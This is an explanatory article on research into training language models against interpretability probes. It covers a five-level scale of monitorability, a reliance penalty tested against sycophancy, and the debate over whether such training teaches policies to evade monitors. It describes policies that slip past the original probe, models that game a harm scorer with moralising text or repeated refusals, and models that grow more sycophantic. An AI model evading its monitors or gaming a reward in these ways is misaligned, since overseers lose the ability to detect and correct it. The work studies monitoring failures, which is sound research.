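Longer training made both approaches worse. After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, the original probe's AUC on Mistral was 0.30, so it tended to rank safe answers as more harmful than harmful ones. With the frozen scorer, the models eventually wrote long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which got low harm scores but were of little use. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences between methods may be due to chance, but the main differences are large and appear in both models.

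### Five levels of monitoring

Saying that a behaviour "can still be monitored" after such training is ambiguous, because the old probe may fail where a new one works. Fel and colleagues therefore define five levels, each allowing more of the original monitor to change.

| Level | Monitor that works after training | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe | The old monitor still separates the cases |
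| 2 | A new linear probe on the same layer | The concept is still linearly readable there |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe on the same layer | The layer still contains the information in some form |
| 4 | A probe on another layer | The information is readable elsewhere in the model |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | The case is recognisable from outside |

When gradients passed through the score, the Countdown policy failed at level 1 and passed at level 2. The harmlessness models showed the same pattern. New linear probes reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86 after 50 updates, and nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04.

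An experiment with an image classifier shows why the higher levels are needed. Fel and colleagues trained the classifier to recognise birds while a method called LEACE removed linearly readable information about the background from one layer. The original probe's AUC for the background fell to 0.44 and a new linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. A developer who tested only linear probes on the layer where LEACE was applied would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

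The levels also have different drawbacks for an operator. At level 1, the operator can keep using the old probe but may need to adjust its threshold. At level 2, the operator needs new labelled examples, and a policy that has largely stopped misbehaving produces few. Level 5 provides no evidence about what the policy represents, because the separate model may recognise the problem from the text.

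None of the levels shows that the policy uses the concept. A low probe score after training is also poor evidence of good behaviour if that score was part of the reward, so the researchers measured peeking and harmful answers separately from the probes.

### Penalising use instead of presence

A penalty on the probe score discourages signs of a concept in the policy's runs. Sometimes a developer wants the model to recognise something without acting on it. For example, a model that screens job applications may detect the applicant's gender, but its rating should not depend on it. Fel and colleagues propose penalising this dependence, which they call reliance. One version of the penalty for a concept value h is

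(rate at which the output changes with h × h)²

In the toy maze policy, where score = 2 × h1 + 0 × h2, the penalty on h1 is (2 × 1)² = 4 when h1 is 1. The penalty on h2, the direction of the cheese, is 0 because the policy does not use it.

The researchers tested the method on a language model, OLMo 3 7B, during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Without the reliance penalty, this training made the model more sycophantic, meaning it more often abandoned its answer when a user disagreed. A judge model found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples, and removing suspicious examples helped little. With the penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its earlier level and the model kept nearly all the benefits of the training. The original probe's AUC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe had a perfect AUC.

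The penalty has h as a factor, so a network can also bring it to zero in an unintended way, by no longer encoding the concept. This happened in some of the image classifiers, and people could then no longer read the concept from the layer. For monitoring, it would be better if the network kept encoding the concept but stopped using it.

### The case against training on a monitor

Critics of such training argue that a policy may keep the unwanted behaviour and lose only the sign of it that the monitor detects. The same concern is a reason for not showing graders the chain of thought. Fel and colleagues name the writer Zvi Mowshowitz among those who would avoid such training. They also cite earlier studies in which training on a probe's score taught policies to evade the probe, and warn that this can happen even without gradients through the score.

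Fel and colleagues accept the risk but argue that developers should measure these failures and learn to control them, because in their experiments a monitor at one of the higher levels could usually still detect a concept that the original probe missed. They add that ordinary training can also make a model harder to monitor. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether developers can anticipate how a monitor will fail. Fel and colleagues do not claim that their list of failures is complete, and they found that longer training can weaken the original probe even with a frozen scorer. Their largest language model had 32 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the results will hold for frontier models and much longer training.
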